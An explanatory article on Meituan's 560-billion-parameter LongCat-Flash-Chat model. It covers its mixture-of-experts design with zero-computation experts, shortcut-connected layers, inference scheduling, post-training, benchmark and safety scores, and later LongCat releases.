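# LongCat-Flash-Chat: the architecture, training and inference speed of Meituan's 560-billion-parameter model

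## What LongCat-Flash-Chat is and how such a model works

LongCat-Flash-Chat is a large language model from Meituan, a Chinese company whose main business is food delivery and other local services. Like other language models, it takes in text and predicts what comes next, one token at a time. A token is a word or a piece of a word. The model has about 560 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, but it uses only 18.6 to 31.3 billion of them for any one token, or about 27 billion on average.

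Meituan released the model on 1 September 2025 on GitHub, the model-sharing site Hugging Face and its own website, according to Caixin's *Meituan Enters Open-Source AI Race With LongCat Model* (2025). Anyone can download the weights (the parameters) and run them on their own machines. The model card, Meituan's *LongCat-Flash-Chat*, puts both weights and code under the MIT licence, which lets people use, change and sell the software with almost no conditions, though it grants no rights to Meituan's trademarks or patents. "LongCat-Flash" refers to both the architecture and the model family. Meituan trained the "Chat" version further to hold conversations and use tools.

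Meituan calls LongCat-Flash-Chat a "non-thinking" model, meaning that it starts its answer straight away. By 2025 many developers were training models to write out a long chain of reasoning first, which helps with hard problems but takes more time and money. LongCat-Flash-Chat can still work through a sum step by step inside its answer, and Meituan trained it on solutions of that kind, so Caixin's statement that it lacks reasoning capabilities is a little too strong.

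Most of what follows comes from the developer's own account, the Meituan LongCat Team's *LongCat-Flash Technical Report* (2025).

### A transformer layer

LongCat-Flash is a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. A tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary of 131,072. The model then looks up a vector for each token, which is a list of 6,144 numbers. This length is called the hidden size. The vectors pass through 28 layers, and each layer adds something to them. After the last layer, the model turns the last token's vector into a probability for every entry in the vocabulary, picks a next token, appends it to the text and starts again. Unless the model has some way of drafting ahead, an answer of a thousand tokens takes roughly a thousand passes through the layers, so small delays inside a layer add up.

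An ordinary transformer layer does two jobs. The first is attention, which moves information between tokens. For each token, the attention block computes a query, a key and a value. It compares the token's query with the keys of all the tokens so far, then mixes those tokens' values, giving more weight to the ones whose keys match better. In "The courier lost the parcel because it had no label", this is how the vector for "it" can pick up information from "parcel". Each attention block in LongCat-Flash has 64 heads that do this in parallel, each working with vectors of 128 numbers.

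The feed-forward network (FFN) does the second job, and it processes each token separately. It multiplies the token's vector by a large matrix, applies a simple non-linear function, and multiplies the result by another matrix to return the vector to its original length of 6,144 numbers. An FFN is "dense" if every token uses all of the network's weights.

Attention uses memory, which affects inference speed. The keys and values of earlier tokens do not change, so a server stores them instead of recomputing them for each new token. With 64 heads of 128 numbers each, plain attention would store 16,384 numbers per token in every attention block. LongCat-Flash stores about a thirty-second of that by using multi-head latent attention (MLA), a method from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. MLA compresses the keys and values into one shared vector, here of 512 numbers, and adds a short key that encodes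 the token's position.

This saving makes long contexts more practical. The model accepts a context of 128k tokens, about as much text as a novel. With two attention blocks per layer and two bytes per number, a full context would take up about 240 gigabytes without MLA and about 7.5 gigabytes with it, leaving out the position keys. Nvidia's H800, the chip on which Meituan measured the model's speed, has 80 gigabytes of memory.

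### Experts and the router

In a dense model, doubling the weights roughly doubles the computation for every token. A mixture of experts (MoE) loosens that link. In place of one big feed-forward network, the layer holds many small ones, the experts, and each token uses only a few. A small component called the router scores all the experts for each token and selects the K with the highest scores. In LongCat-Flash, K is 12. The layer then adds up what the selected experts return, giving each one the weight of its score:

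output = g₁E₁(x) + g₂E₂(x) + … + g₁₂E₁₂(x)

Here x is the token's vector, Eᵢ(x) is the output of the i-th selected expert, and gᵢ is the router's score for that expert. The router and experts are trained together, without anyone assigning subjects to the experts in advance, and it is often hard to describe what an expert specializes in.

Each layer of LongCat-Flash has a pool of 768 experts. Of these, 512 are FFN experts, each a small feed-forward network with its own weights. The other 256 are zero-computation experts, which return their input vector unchanged. The router picks 12 experts for each token from the whole pool, so the amount of computation and the number of active parameters vary from token to token.

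The gap between total and active parameters comes from the experts, and the published dimensions are enough to check this. If each FFN expert consists of three matrices, as is usual in recent models, an inner width of 2,048 gives it about 38 million weights. Each of the 28 layers has 512 such experts, for a total of 541 billion weights, so nearly the whole model consists of experts. A token uses eight FFN experts per layer on average, or about 8.5 billion of those weights. Its other active parameters are in the attention blocks, the dense networks and the output step, which every token uses.

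Other large models also use only a fraction of their parameters for each token. The *LongCat-Flash Technical Report* lists DeepSeek-V3.1 at 671 billion parameters with 37 billion active, and Kimi-K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, at 1,043 billion with 32 billion active. The number of active parameters largely determines the amount of arithmetic per token, while the total determines how much memory the model requires, because any of the experts may be used for the next token and all of them have to be kept in memory.

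LongCat-Flash's weights alone take up about 1.1 terabytes of memory at two bytes per parameter. The team's deployment guide, LMSYS's *LongCat-Flash* (2025), therefore specifies at least 16 H800 chips in two machines. If the weights are rounded to one byte each, a single machine with eight larger-memory chips is enough.

### Why communication becomes the bottleneck

No single chip can hold the model, so its operators have to divide it among several. The usual method for a mixture-of-experts (MoE) model is expert parallelism, in which each chip stores some of the experts. Every MoE layer then needs two rounds of communication. In the first, called dispatch, each chip sends its tokens' vectors to the chips that hold the experts the router picked for them. In the second, called combine, the chips send the results back and the layer adds them up.

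These steps leave chips idle when they could be computing. An expert cannot start until its tokens arrive, and in a conventional design the next part of the model cannot start until the experts' results are back.

Using as few chips as possible could reduce this problem, but it would make the model more expensive to serve. To use an expert, a chip must first read that expert's weights from memory, which takes about as long for one token as for fifty. Serving the model cheaply therefore means processing many users' tokens together in a batch, so that each expert processes many tokens whenever its weights are loaded. The more experts there are, the larger the batch has to be. With eight out of 512 FFN experts in use per token, a batch of 640 tokens gives each expert an average of only ten. Large batches also need memory for all those users' stored keys and values, which operators free up by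 spreading the experts over more chips, so that each chip holds fewer of them. LMSYS describes the same sequence, in which wide expert parallelism frees memory and allows bigger batches, and communication then limits the speed.

The LongCat team estimates that in DeepSeek-V3, moving tokens to and from the experts takes more than ten times as long as the experts' own computation. For one layer, with the experts spread over 128 chips and 96 requests on each, the team puts dispatch at 275 microseconds, combine at 551 and the computation at 77. These figures are calculated from published hardware and software speeds, not measured on a running system, but the gap is large enough that moderate errors would not change which takes longer.

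Developers can reduce the traffic, or they can hide the delay it causes by giving the chips something else to compute while the vectors are in transit. That other work can't depend on the experts' results, and a standard layer has little work of that kind. LongCat-Flash uses a different layer, the shortcut-connected MoE (ScMoE), in which the experts take their input from an earlier point, so more of this work is available.

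### One token through one layer

Take the token "it" from the sentence about the parcel, arriving at one of the 28 layers as a vector of 6,144 numbers.

The vector first enters an MLA block, which compares it with the tokens before it and adds information from them. The updated vector then goes through two paths in parallel.

On the first route, the vector goes to the router, which computes 768 scores, all positive and adding up to one. Before picking the top 12, the router adds a small correction to each score, called the expert bias, to steer how often each expert is used. The correction affects only the selection; the weights in the final sum are the original scores. If the router picks nine FFN experts and three zero-computation experts, dispatch sends copies of the vector to the chips that hold the nine FFN experts, each of those experts runs its small network, and combine brings the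 results back. The three zero-computation experts contribute the vector itself, which requires no computation or transfer between chips.

On the second route, the same vector passes through a dense feed-forward network with an inner width of 12,288, six times that of an expert. It then goes through a second MLA block and a second dense network, and none of these three steps depends on the experts' results.

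The layer ends by adding the experts' weighted sum to the vector from the dense route, and passes the result to the next layer.

A layer of this kind contains about as much as two ordinary ones. DeepSeek-V3 has 61 layers and LongCat-Flash has 28, but each LongCat-Flash layer has two attention blocks and each DeepSeek-V3 layer has one, so LongCat-Flash has 56 attention blocks to DeepSeek-V3's 61. LongCat-Flash sends tokens to the experts and collects the results far fewer times, however.

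### From base model to chat model

Meituan first made a base model through pre-training, the long stage in which a model learns to predict ordinary text. A base model continues whatever text it is given and does not reliably follow instructions. To turn it into a chat model, the team trained it further on reasoning and coding problems, tool use, and general behavior such as following instructions and refusing harmful requests.

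Meituan's priority was tool use. It wanted the model to work as an agent, which completes a task by calling tools such as a search or a booking system, reading the results and deciding what to do next. Good training tasks for this are scarce, so the team generated them artificially. It used language models to list 1,600 applications in 40 domains, built 80,000 mock tools from them, and linked the tools in a graph by their dependencies. A random walk through the graph picks the tools for a task, and a longer walk makes the task harder. The team then used other models to create a user with a particular way of speaking and willingness to talk, write the request, add distracting details and write a grading checklist.

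The team wrote a safety policy with more than 40 categories of request and five types of response: comply, comply with a guideline, refuse softly, refuse softly with a guideline, or refuse outright. Software sorted example requests into the categories, and people verified the labels and reviewed the responses before the model trained on them.

Meituan's scores from September 2025, now of historical interest, compare LongCat-Flash-Chat with other models in non-thinking mode. Its strength was tool use. It scored 73.68 on the telecom part of τ²-Bench, which tests agents in customer-service conversations, ahead of Kimi-K2 in second place with 67.50. Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet scored higher on the airline and retail parts. On TerminalBench, a set of command-line tasks, LongCat-Flash-Chat came second with 39.51, just behind Claude 4 Sonnet's 40.74. On SWE-Bench-Verified, which tests whether a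 model can fix real bugs in software projects, it scored 60.4, behind three of its six rivals. It was weak on GraphWalks, where a model has to trace connections through a graph written out in a very long text. It scored 51.05 against 85.02 for OpenAI's GPT-4.1, so having a 128k context did not guarantee that the model could use the text in it.

On AceBench, another tool-use test, Kimi-K2 led with 82.2 and LongCat-Flash-Chat came fourth with 76.1. Meituan notes on the model card that it took some rivals' scores from other public reports, including the SWE-Bench-Verified scores of Claude 4 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3.1, so those comparisons may mix different test set-ups.

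### Safety scores

The team also compared the models on four categories of risk. Higher is better.

| Category | LongCat-Flash | DeepSeek-V3.1 | Qwen3-235B | Kimi-K2 | GPT-4.1 | Claude 4 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 83.98 | 82.79 | 80.82 | 53.91 | 56.19 | 66.56 |
| Criminal | 91.24 | 87.83 | 89.13 | 77.19 | 81.58 | 87.58 |
| Misinformation | 81.72 | 83.17 | 77.76 | 42.68 | 45.49 | 54.91 |
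| Privacy | 93.98 | 98.80 | 98.80 | 96.39 | 98.80 | 100.00 |

The "harmful" category covers violence, hate speech, self-harm and similar content. LongCat-Flash-Chat scores highest of the models compared in that category and on criminal requests, and lowest on privacy. The privacy gap may amount to only a few questions. All the privacy scores correspond to whole numbers of correct answers out of 83, and if the test had 83 questions, LongCat-Flash-Chat missed five, Kimi-K2 missed three, and most of the others missed one.

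It is hard to conclude much from the table. The test questions are private, so nobody outside Meituan can repeat the comparison, and the *LongCat-Flash Technical Report* gives neither the number of questions nor the grading rules. Meituan also wrote the policy it trained its model on. If the grading followed that policy, a rival model could lose points for following different rules, which might explain part of Kimi-K2's score of 42.68 on misinformation.

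The four categories also don't cover everything that developers now test for. The team describes no tests for dangerous capabilities, such as whether the model could substantially help someone plan a cyberattack or make a biological weapon. On the model card, Meituan leaves it to developers to assess safety before using the model in sensitive settings.

### Successors

Meituan has since released two much larger models. LongCat-2.0 came out on 30 June 2026 with 1.6 trillion parameters, about 48 billion of them active per token. Users can switch its thinking mode on or off, according to the model card, Meituan's *LongCat-2.0*. Shen's *Meituan debuts China’s biggest AI model trained on local chips* (2026) reported that Meituan said it had used Chinese chips for both pre-training and inference. LongCat-2.5 followed on 2 November 2026 with the same total and active parameter counts, and it takes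 images as well as text, according to TechNode's *Meituan launches LongCat-2.5 multimodal AI model for extended coding tasks* (2026). Meituan says it also trained this model entirely on Chinese hardware, and it published the weights under the MIT licence a week after the launch, according to Techkoll's *Meituan släpper öppna vikter till LongCat-2.5, tränad på kinesiska chip* (2026).

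## Zero-computation experts: spending different amounts of computation on different tokens

Some tokens are easier to predict than others. After "New York Stock", the next word is nearly always "Exchange", while the word after "The courier lost the" could be almost anything. An ordinary mixture-of-experts model runs the same number of experts in both cases. In speculative decoding, a small model drafts tokens for a large one to check, and the small model gets most of the easy tokens right. The LongCat team takes this as evidence that using the same amount of computation on every token is wasteful.

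Zero-computation experts let the amount of work vary, because they can take up some of a token's 12 selections.

### The routing formula

The *LongCat-Flash Technical Report* defines the output of the expert layer for token t as a weighted sum over the whole pool:

MoE(xₜ) = Σ gᵢ Eᵢ(xₜ), for i = 1 to N + Z

gᵢ = R(xₜ)ᵢ if R(xₜ)ᵢ + bᵢ is among the K highest such values, otherwise 0

Eᵢ(xₜ) = FFNᵢ(xₜ) if i ≤ N, and xₜ if i > N

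Here xₜ is the token's vector as it enters the layer. N is the number of FFN experts (512), Z the number of zero-computation experts (256) and K the number selected (12). R(xₜ)ᵢ is the router's score for expert i, and bᵢ is the expert bias, which affects the selection but not the weight gᵢ.

Every zero-computation expert returns its input xₜ unchanged, so their combined contribution is xₜ multiplied by the sum of their scores. If the router selects three of them for a token, with scores of 0.02, 0.01 and 0.01, they add 0.04xₜ to the output. Nobody labels tokens as easy or hard, so the router has to learn during training when to select these experts.

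### Where the idea came from

Two papers from 2024 developed experts of this kind. One of them, *MoE++* (Jin, Zhu and colleagues), proposed three types. A zero expert returns a vector of zeros, so it adds nothing. A copy expert returns its input. A constant expert returns α₁x + α₂v, a blend of its input x and a learned vector v in proportions computed from the token. Of these three, LongCat-Flash uses only the copy expert.

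The MoE++ models had 0.6 to 7 billion parameters and selected two experts for each token. After training on 100 billion tokens, the largest averaged 53.1 on nine benchmarks, compared with 52.3 for an ordinary mixture-of-experts model of the same size, and its expert layers processed about 28% more tokens per second. When the team sent many more tokens to the zero-computation experts in the smallest model, its expert layers ran more than twice as fast as the ordinary model's, but its average score fell to 43.4, below the ordinary model's 44.3.

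Jin and colleagues also tested the three versions separately in a 1-billion-parameter model. The ordinary model averaged 46.6. Adding only zero experts raised the average to 47.0, only copy experts to 47.2, and only constant experts to 47.4. Adding all three raised it to 47.7. Differences of 0.2 points are too small to rank the versions with any confidence.

In *AdaMoE*, Zeng, Miao and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned existing models with added "null experts", which return zeros by default, though the definition also allows them to return copies of their input. Mixtral-8x7B, an open model, normally uses two of eight experts per token in each layer. Null experts lowered that average to 1.66 and cut computation by 15%. Average accuracy on six benchmarks was 85.35%, compared with 84.64% after ordinary fine-tuning, with higher scores on four benchmarks and lower scores on two.

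AdaMoE used less computation in total. Meituan instead fixed the average at eight FFN experts per token and let the router assign more experts to some tokens than to others.

### From experts to active parameters

The published dimensions reproduce the range of 18.6 to 31.3 billion active parameters, assuming each layer has two dense networks. Each FFN expert has 3 × 6,144 × 2,048 ≈ 37.7 million weights, so using one more expert in each of the 28 layers adds about 1.06 billion active parameters.

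| FFN experts used in every layer | Parameters in those experts | Total active parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 18.6 billion |
| 8 | 8.5 billion | 27.1 billion |
| 12 | 12.7 billion | 31.3 billion |

Every token uses the 18.6 billion parameters in the first row. The dense networks account for about 12.7 billion, the attention blocks for about 5.1 billion and the output step for 0.8 billion. The attention figure also assumes position keys of 64 numbers, as in DeepSeek-V3. With only one dense network per layer, the minimum would be about 12 billion, so assuming two seems safe.

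### Holding the average at eight

Left alone, the model uses too few zero-computation experts. This is unsurprising, because running another FFN expert can help with the prediction and the basic training objective attaches no cost to it. The LongCat team corrects for this by updating the bias of each FFN expert at every training step:

Δbᵢ = μ × (Kₑ/K × 1/N − Tᵢ/(K × T_all))

Kₑ, the intended number of FFN experts per token, is eight. T_all is the number of tokens in the batch, Tᵢ is the number that went to expert i, and μ sets the size of the adjustment. The first fraction is the expert's target share of all selections and the second is its actual share.

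Each FFN expert should receive 8/512 of the tokens, or 1.56%. If an expert receives 2%, the target share minus the actual share, divided by 12, is about −0.00036. The expert's bias therefore falls by about 0.00036μ, which makes it slightly less likely to rank in the top 12. If an expert receives only 1%, its bias rises by about 0.00047μ.

The biases of the zero-computation experts stay fixed. If each of the 512 FFN experts receives 1.56% of tokens, the average token uses eight FFN experts and four zero-computation experts. This target matches the make-up of the pool, since FFN experts are two thirds of the 768 experts and take two thirds of each token's 12 selections on average.

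The team describes the rule as a PID controller, a standard engineering tool that responds to an error's present size, its accumulated sum and its rate of change. The printed formula has a single error term, which accumulates in the bias from one step to the next, so it corresponds only to the second response. The rule differs from the earlier method it builds on, which moves each bias by a fixed amount however large the error is. The team found that large batches and a μ that shrinks over time made the average steadier.

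Balancing the experts over a whole batch still allows a single text to send most of its tokens to the same few chips. To prevent this, the team adds a load-balance loss to the training objective:

L = α × Σ fⱼPⱼ, for j = 1 to D + 1

For this purpose, the FFN experts are divided into D groups according to how they are spread over devices, and all 256 zero-computation experts form one extra group. Pⱼ is the router's total score for group j, averaged over tokens. fⱼ compares the group's use with its target, which is 8/D selections per token for each group of FFN experts and four for the extra group. The coefficient α sets the strength of the term, which must not overwhelm the main objective.

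If the router sends six selections per token to zero-computation experts instead of four, f for that group is 1.5, while the FFN groups average 0.75. Training can then reduce the loss by shifting score from the zero-computation group to the others. When every group is on target, all the f values equal one and shifting score no longer reduces the loss. The notation doesn't make clear whether a token that selects three experts from one group counts once or three times, but the intended ratio of eight to four requires counting it three times.

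Treating the zero-computation experts as one group makes sense because they are identical, so it doesn't matter which one a token selects. Zeng and colleagues had found that balancing load among individual null experts could significantly harm performance, and they used an average over the null experts instead.

Both methods control average computation. Li (2026) points out in *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* that difficult tokens can arrive together, so a fixed average does not limit how long the slowest requests take.

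### Does uneven spending help?

Meituan's main evidence is a comparison between two smaller models. One used eight FFN experts for every token, with 6 billion active parameters. The other selected 12 experts per token from a pool that included zero-computation experts, so its active parameters varied from 4.2 to 7.0 billion. It still averaged eight FFN experts per token, to within 1%, so both models used about the same computation overall. The second model had a consistently lower validation loss, which measures prediction error on text kept out of training.

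This is a fair test of whether the design improves prediction for the same computation, but it is less informative about why. The second model could use different amounts of computation on different tokens, but its expert layers also passed on a copy of their input, which the first model's did not. A third model with eight FFN experts and four copies of the input for every token would have separated the two effects. The team also reports only the loss for this comparison, not task scores, and it did not train a 560-billion-parameter model without zero-computation experts.

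In the full training run, the average number of FFN experts per token settled at eight in all layers after about 20 billion tokens, roughly a thousandth of the way through pre-training, and then fluctuated by less than 1%. The standard deviation across tokens rose to about 3. It would be about 1.6 if each of the 12 selections were a random draw from the pool, so the number of FFN experts clearly depends on the token.

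A token would reach the lower limit of 18.6 billion parameters only if it used no FFN experts in any of the 28 layers, and the upper limit of 31.3 billion only if it used 12 in every layer, so few tokens may come close to either. How much the total varies between tokens depends on how closely the counts in a token's layers agree. With a standard deviation of 3 experts within each layer, the standard deviation of the total would be only about 0.6 billion parameters if the counts in different layers were unrelated, because high and low counts would mostly cancel out. If each token had the same count in every layer, the standard deviation of the total would be about 3.2 billion.

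### Which tokens get less

The LongCat team looked at how many FFN experts the model used on several benchmarks and for each token in a few sample passages of English, Chinese, mathematics and code. In the first layer, the model uses less computation on punctuation, numbers and function words such as articles and prepositions. The pattern is weaker in the last layer, although in the Chinese passage the tokens just before a punctuation mark tend to get less. The team hypothesizes that the amount of computation depends on the token itself in early layers and on how hard the next token is to predict in later ones.

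Across the benchmarks, English tokens get more computation than Chinese or mathematical ones. This does not fit well with the idea that the model uses more computation on difficult text, since mathematics is hardly easier than ordinary English prose. Mathematical text may get less because it contains many digits and symbols, which get little computation in the first layer however difficult the problem is. MoE++ models also gave mixed results. They used more FFN experts on the harder version of a science quiz than on the easier one, but Jin and colleagues found no general rule that simpler tasks use fewer.

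The *LongCat-Flash Technical Report* says the extra computation goes to tokens of greater "contextual importance". A more direct test would check whether the tokens that get more FFN experts are harder for the model to predict, or whether removing those experts does more damage on those tokens than on others. The averages and sample passages can't answer either question.

### A later test, and the case against copies

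*Improving MoE Compute Efficiency by Composing Weight and Data Sparsity* (Kilian, Mkrtchyan and colleagues, 2026) reports a broader set of comparisons at equal computation. Its null experts return zeros, and the model rescales the weights of the selected real experts so that selecting a null expert does not shrink the output. Any gain therefore comes from distributing the computation differently, which removes one uncertainty in Meituan's experiment.

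They first kept the average at two real experts per token while raising the number of selections from two to as many as 12. Training loss improved with every increase. Average scores on ten benchmarks did not follow. They peaked when between half and two thirds of the selected experts were real, and when only a quarter were real they fell below those of the model without null experts. LongCat-Flash, at eight out of 12, is at the upper end of the best range. (The paper gives its share as 75%, but eight out of 12 is 67%.)

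Kilian and colleagues suggest that the decline occurs because the router uses one set of scores to determine both how many real experts a token needs and which ones. When null experts dominate the pool, the router may still determine the number well but get worse at selecting the right experts.

They then trained two larger models for longer, on 209 billion tokens. One used four experts for every token. The other selected eight, of which an average of four were real.

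| Average score | Four real experts every time | Four real experts on average |
|---|---|---|
| Pointing at objects in images | 75.7 | 76.4 |
| Reading text in images | 85.9 | 87.2 |
| Counting | 69.8 | 71.9 |
| General | 70.6 | 71.2 |

All four averages improved, though the gains are modest and a few individual benchmarks got worse. With the highest proportion of null experts, text received about 60% of the expert computation despite making up about a quarter of the tokens, because the router skipped so many image tokens. The same image received different amounts of computation depending on the question, which supports the claim that the router takes context into account.

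On the type of expert, however, the paper disagrees with Meituan's choice. The team tried copy experts first and abandoned them, for reasons it sets out in an appendix. A model with zero experts can always fall back on the ordinary design: if two real experts per token is best, the router can select two real and two null experts every time and get exactly the same output. Copy experts rule this out because they always add some of the input. If ρ is the share of selected experts that are real, the output becomes roughly

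(1 − ρ)x + ρ × (output of the ordinary model)

With ρ at two thirds, a third of the result would be the unchanged input. A router can avoid this dilution by selecting only real experts or only copies, and the team's maps of copy-expert models show tokens moving towards these extremes. In some runs the model sent nearly all image tokens to copy experts within the first few hundred training steps. Kilian and colleagues suspect that dilution is why Meituan did not use a larger share of zero-computation experts.

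LongCat-Flash does not appear to have a severe all-or-nothing problem. If two thirds of tokens used 12 FFN experts and the rest used none, the average would still be eight, but the standard deviation would be about 5.7 instead of 3. The dilution formula also does not apply exactly, because it gives every selected expert the same weight. LongCat-Flash weights each expert by its score, so a copy with a low score adds little of the input.

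The argument for zero experts is plausible, but nobody has tested it on a model like Meituan's. Kilian and colleagues started from dense language models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters and converted them into mixtures of 64 experts that process images as well as text. Images contain many tokens that a model can safely skip, such as patches of blank background, and the worst failures with copy experts involved image tokens. LongCat-Flash is far larger, and Meituan trained it as a mixture of experts from the start, on text. The appendix also relies on routing maps and observations from training, and gives no benchmark scores comparing copy and zero experts. In the small MoE++ comparison, which did include them, copy experts scored slightly higher.

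Meituan kept the mechanism in later models. *LongCat-Flash-Lite*, a smaller model with 68.5 billion parameters, uses between 2.9 and 4.5 billion parameters per token. For LongCat-2.0, Meituan gives a range of 33 to 56 billion and an average of about 48 billion. The average is about two thirds of the way up the range, as in LongCat-Flash, which suggests that the share of real experts has hardly changed. LongCat-2.0 also seems to have kept the zero-computation experts, since pipenetwork's *LongCat-2.0-2bit*, an outside developer's compressed version of the published weights, lists "identity experts" among its components.

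## The shortcut connection and the speed of inference

Zero-computation experts need no communication, but each token also uses an average of eight FFN experts, which must receive its vector and send back results. The shortcut connection lets the chips do other computation during this communication.

### Where an ordinary layer waits

In a conventional mixture-of-experts layer, each step depends on the one before it:

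attention → router → dispatch → experts → combine → next layer

The chips therefore wait twice in every layer, once for dispatch and once for combine.

How long chips wait for data depends on the links between them. Cai, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Shortcut-connected Expert Parallelism for Accelerating Mixture of Experts*, timed a small image model on eight chips. Communication took 60% of the expert layer's time over slow PCIe links and 15% over NVLink, Nvidia's fast connection between chips in one machine. With more than one machine, communication's share rose to nearly 50%, even with NVLink inside each.

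Engineers already had two ways to hide part of the communication time. Pipelining divides the tokens into chunks, so that the chips can process one chunk while another is in transit, but no computation overlaps with sending the first chunk or returning the last. A shared expert, which every token uses, can run during communication, but it is only one small network and so provides little computation to fill that time.

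### An earlier input for the experts

Cai and colleagues, at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (Guangzhou), changed where the experts get their input. LongCat-Flash follows their design. Leaving out normalization, one of its layers computes:

h₁ = x + Attention₁(x)

h₂ = h₁ + Dense₁(h₁)

h₃ = h₂ + Attention₂(h₂)

output = h₃ + Dense₂(h₃) + MoE(h₁)

The shortcut is in the last term, where the experts take h₁ as input instead of h₃. Dispatch can therefore start right after the first attention block rather than after the second, and the chips can compute the two dense networks and the second attention block while the vectors are in transit.

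Cai and colleagues tried three starting points for the shortcut in an image model. Accuracy was 79.14% with the preceding block's output, 79.20% with its input, and 79.38% with the vector between its attention and dense network. They adopted the last of these, which also allows more overlap than the output does, though the differences in accuracy are small.

They report that training improved by 30% on slow links and 11% on fast ones, and inference by 40% and 15%. These percentages match reductions in time, since training on the slow links ran 1.43 times as fast and inference 1.66 times as fast.

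The shortcut accounts for only part of that speedup. The baseline sent each token to two experts, while the new design sent it to one and used a shared expert in place of the other, which halved the traffic. On the slow links, an ordinary shared-expert model without the shortcut trained 1.24 times as fast as the baseline and ran inference 1.35 times as fast. Compared with that model, the shortcut made training about 15% faster and inference about 23% faster. On the fast links, where the tests used a GPT-2-style language model, the gains were about 8% for training and 10% for inference.

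### Does the earlier input hurt quality?

Cai and colleagues found little sign of a loss in quality, although the experts now work on a vector that has been through less of the network. Their image model scored 79.38%, against 79.33% for the two-expert baseline and 79.53% for the shared-expert model. Their language model did slightly better than both alternatives, with a perplexity (a measure of prediction error) of 17.62 against 19.18 and 17.94.

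This is likely because each block only adds to the vector, so h₁ and h₃ remain similar. When Cai and colleagues had one router choose an expert for both versions of a token's vector, it picked the same expert for up to 98% of tokens. The agreement fell later in training, especially in the last expert layer.

These were small models with eight experts per layer. Meituan repeated the comparison at larger sizes, training models with and without the shortcut:

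| Active parameters | Total parameters | Type of attention |
|---|---|---|
| 2.4 billion | 16 billion | MLA |
| 3 billion | 20 billion | Multi-head, with separate keys and values for each head |
| 15 billion | 193 billion | Grouped-query, with keys and values shared among several heads |

The training-loss curves were nearly identical at every size, and the largest model has about a third of LongCat-Flash's total parameters. This is good evidence that the shortcut does no serious damage. It is weaker evidence for the team's stronger claim that the design is "quality-neutral", because the team gives no benchmark scores for these models. The team notes elsewhere in the *LongCat-Flash Technical Report* that runs whose losses differed by 0.001 or less could still differ by more than five percentage points on benchmarks.

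### The gain in training

In training, the team split each expert layer's tokens into two chunks so that communication for one chunk could overlap with computation in the dense network and with work on the other chunk. The share of time spent on communication that did not overlap with computation fell from 25.3% to 8.4%.

If everything else took as long as before, each training step would be about 18% shorter. The real saving may be smaller, because computation and communication compete for memory bandwidth when they run together, and the team had to limit how much of the chip the expert computation used. The team does not give the step times behind the two percentages.

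### Single batch overlap

For inference, Meituan designed a schedule called single batch overlap (SBO). It processes each layer in four stages:

1. The first attention block runs alone, since everything else in the layer depends on its output.
2. Dispatch sends the vectors to the experts while the chips compute the first dense network and the second attention block's queries, keys and values.
3. The experts run alone.
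4. Combine returns the results while the chips finish the second attention block and compute the second dense network.

The team split the second attention block between stages 2 and 4 because dispatch takes longer than the dense network alone can cover. The schedule also uses two kinds of link at once. Small groups of chips in the same machine share each dense network and exchange data over NVLink, while the experts' data moves between machines over a separate network.

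DeepSeek's method, two-batch overlap, splits users' requests into two batches and computes one while the other's vectors are in transit. This works with an ordinary architecture, but it needs enough requests to fill both batches, and LMSYS notes that it fails for small batches or a single request. Splitting a modest batch is also wasteful, because the chips have to read the experts' weights once for each half. SBO avoids both problems.

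Overlap doesn't help when the router sends far more tokens to some chips than to others. The other chips then have to wait for the busiest one, and Li points out that the shortcut does not remove this imbalance.

### Drafting and checking tokens

LongCat-Flash also speeds up generation with multi-token prediction (MTP), which can produce more than one token per pass. MTP adds a small output head that drafts the token after the one the main model has just produced. In the next pass, the main model processes the confirmed token and the draft together and checks whether the draft matches its own prediction. If it matches, the pass yields two tokens; otherwise, the model replaces the draft with its own prediction and the pass yields one.

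With one draft per pass, the average delay is:

time per token = (drafting time + checking time) / (1 + acceptance rate)

Suppose drafting takes 2% as long as an ordinary pass and checking two tokens takes 10% longer than processing one. At an acceptance rate of 90%, the time per token is 1.12/1.9, or about 59% of what it would be without drafting.

The team compared two heads in a test model with 6 billion active parameters. One was a single dense layer with 1.41% as many active parameters as the main model, and 92.1% of its drafts were accepted on MT-Bench, a set of chat questions. The other was a full shortcut layer with 4.17% as many, and 92.9% of its drafts were accepted. By the formula, the larger head would yield only about 0.4% more tokens per pass with three times the parameters, so the team chose the dense layer. In LongCat-Flash itself, about 90% of the head's drafts were accepted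 on test sets.

The passes became so short that the chips sometimes waited for the server's ordinary processor to issue the next instructions. Meituan therefore had the processor schedule several passes at a time, and combined drafting, checking and the main model's pass into one prepared sequence of operations. Meituan also used separate machines for reading prompts and generating answers, wrote faster communication routines, and rounded most weights to one byte while keeping more precision in sensitive layers. LMSYS describes a version of this set-up built on SGLang, an open-source inference engine that supported the model from its release.

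### The calculated delay

Meituan claims that the design cuts the time per output token (TPOT) by nearly 50% compared with DeepSeek-V3, based on a calculation that assumes 128 chips with 96 requests on each.

| Calculated for one layer | DeepSeek-V3 | LongCat-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| One attention block | 471 µs | 264 µs |
| Dispatch | 275 µs | 236 µs |
| Experts | 77 µs | 60 µs |
| Combine | 551 µs | 472 µs |
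| Number of layers | 61 | 28 |
| Time per output token | 30 ms | 16 ms |

The communication times depend on how much data is sent. With drafting, each of the 96 requests sends two tokens to an average of eight FFN experts. At one byte per number, this comes to 96 × 2 × 8 × 6,144 bytes, or 9.4 megabytes, which takes 236 microseconds at the assumed 40 gigabytes per second. Combine takes twice as long, which is consistent with the results being returned at two bytes per number.

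The team assumes that communication takes longer than the computation that runs alongside it in stages 2 and 4, so only the communication time counts towards the total. A layer then takes 264 + 236 + 60 + 472 = 1,032 microseconds, and 28 layers take 28.9 milliseconds. With an assumed 80% acceptance rate, each pass yields 1.8 tokens, which gives 16 milliseconds per token.

Communication still takes 708 of the 1,032 microseconds. At this batch size, the shortcut mostly hides computation behind communication, and the chips still wait part of the time.

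A LongCat-Flash layer is also slower than a DeepSeek-V3 layer, which takes about 903 microseconds because two-batch overlap hides its attention as well. LongCat-Flash is still faster overall because it needs 28 rounds of communication instead of 61. An ordinary model could also reduce the number of rounds by placing experts after every second attention block. The shortcut itself saves time by hiding the second attention block and the dense networks. By the team's figures, that attention block alone would otherwise add 264 microseconds per layer.

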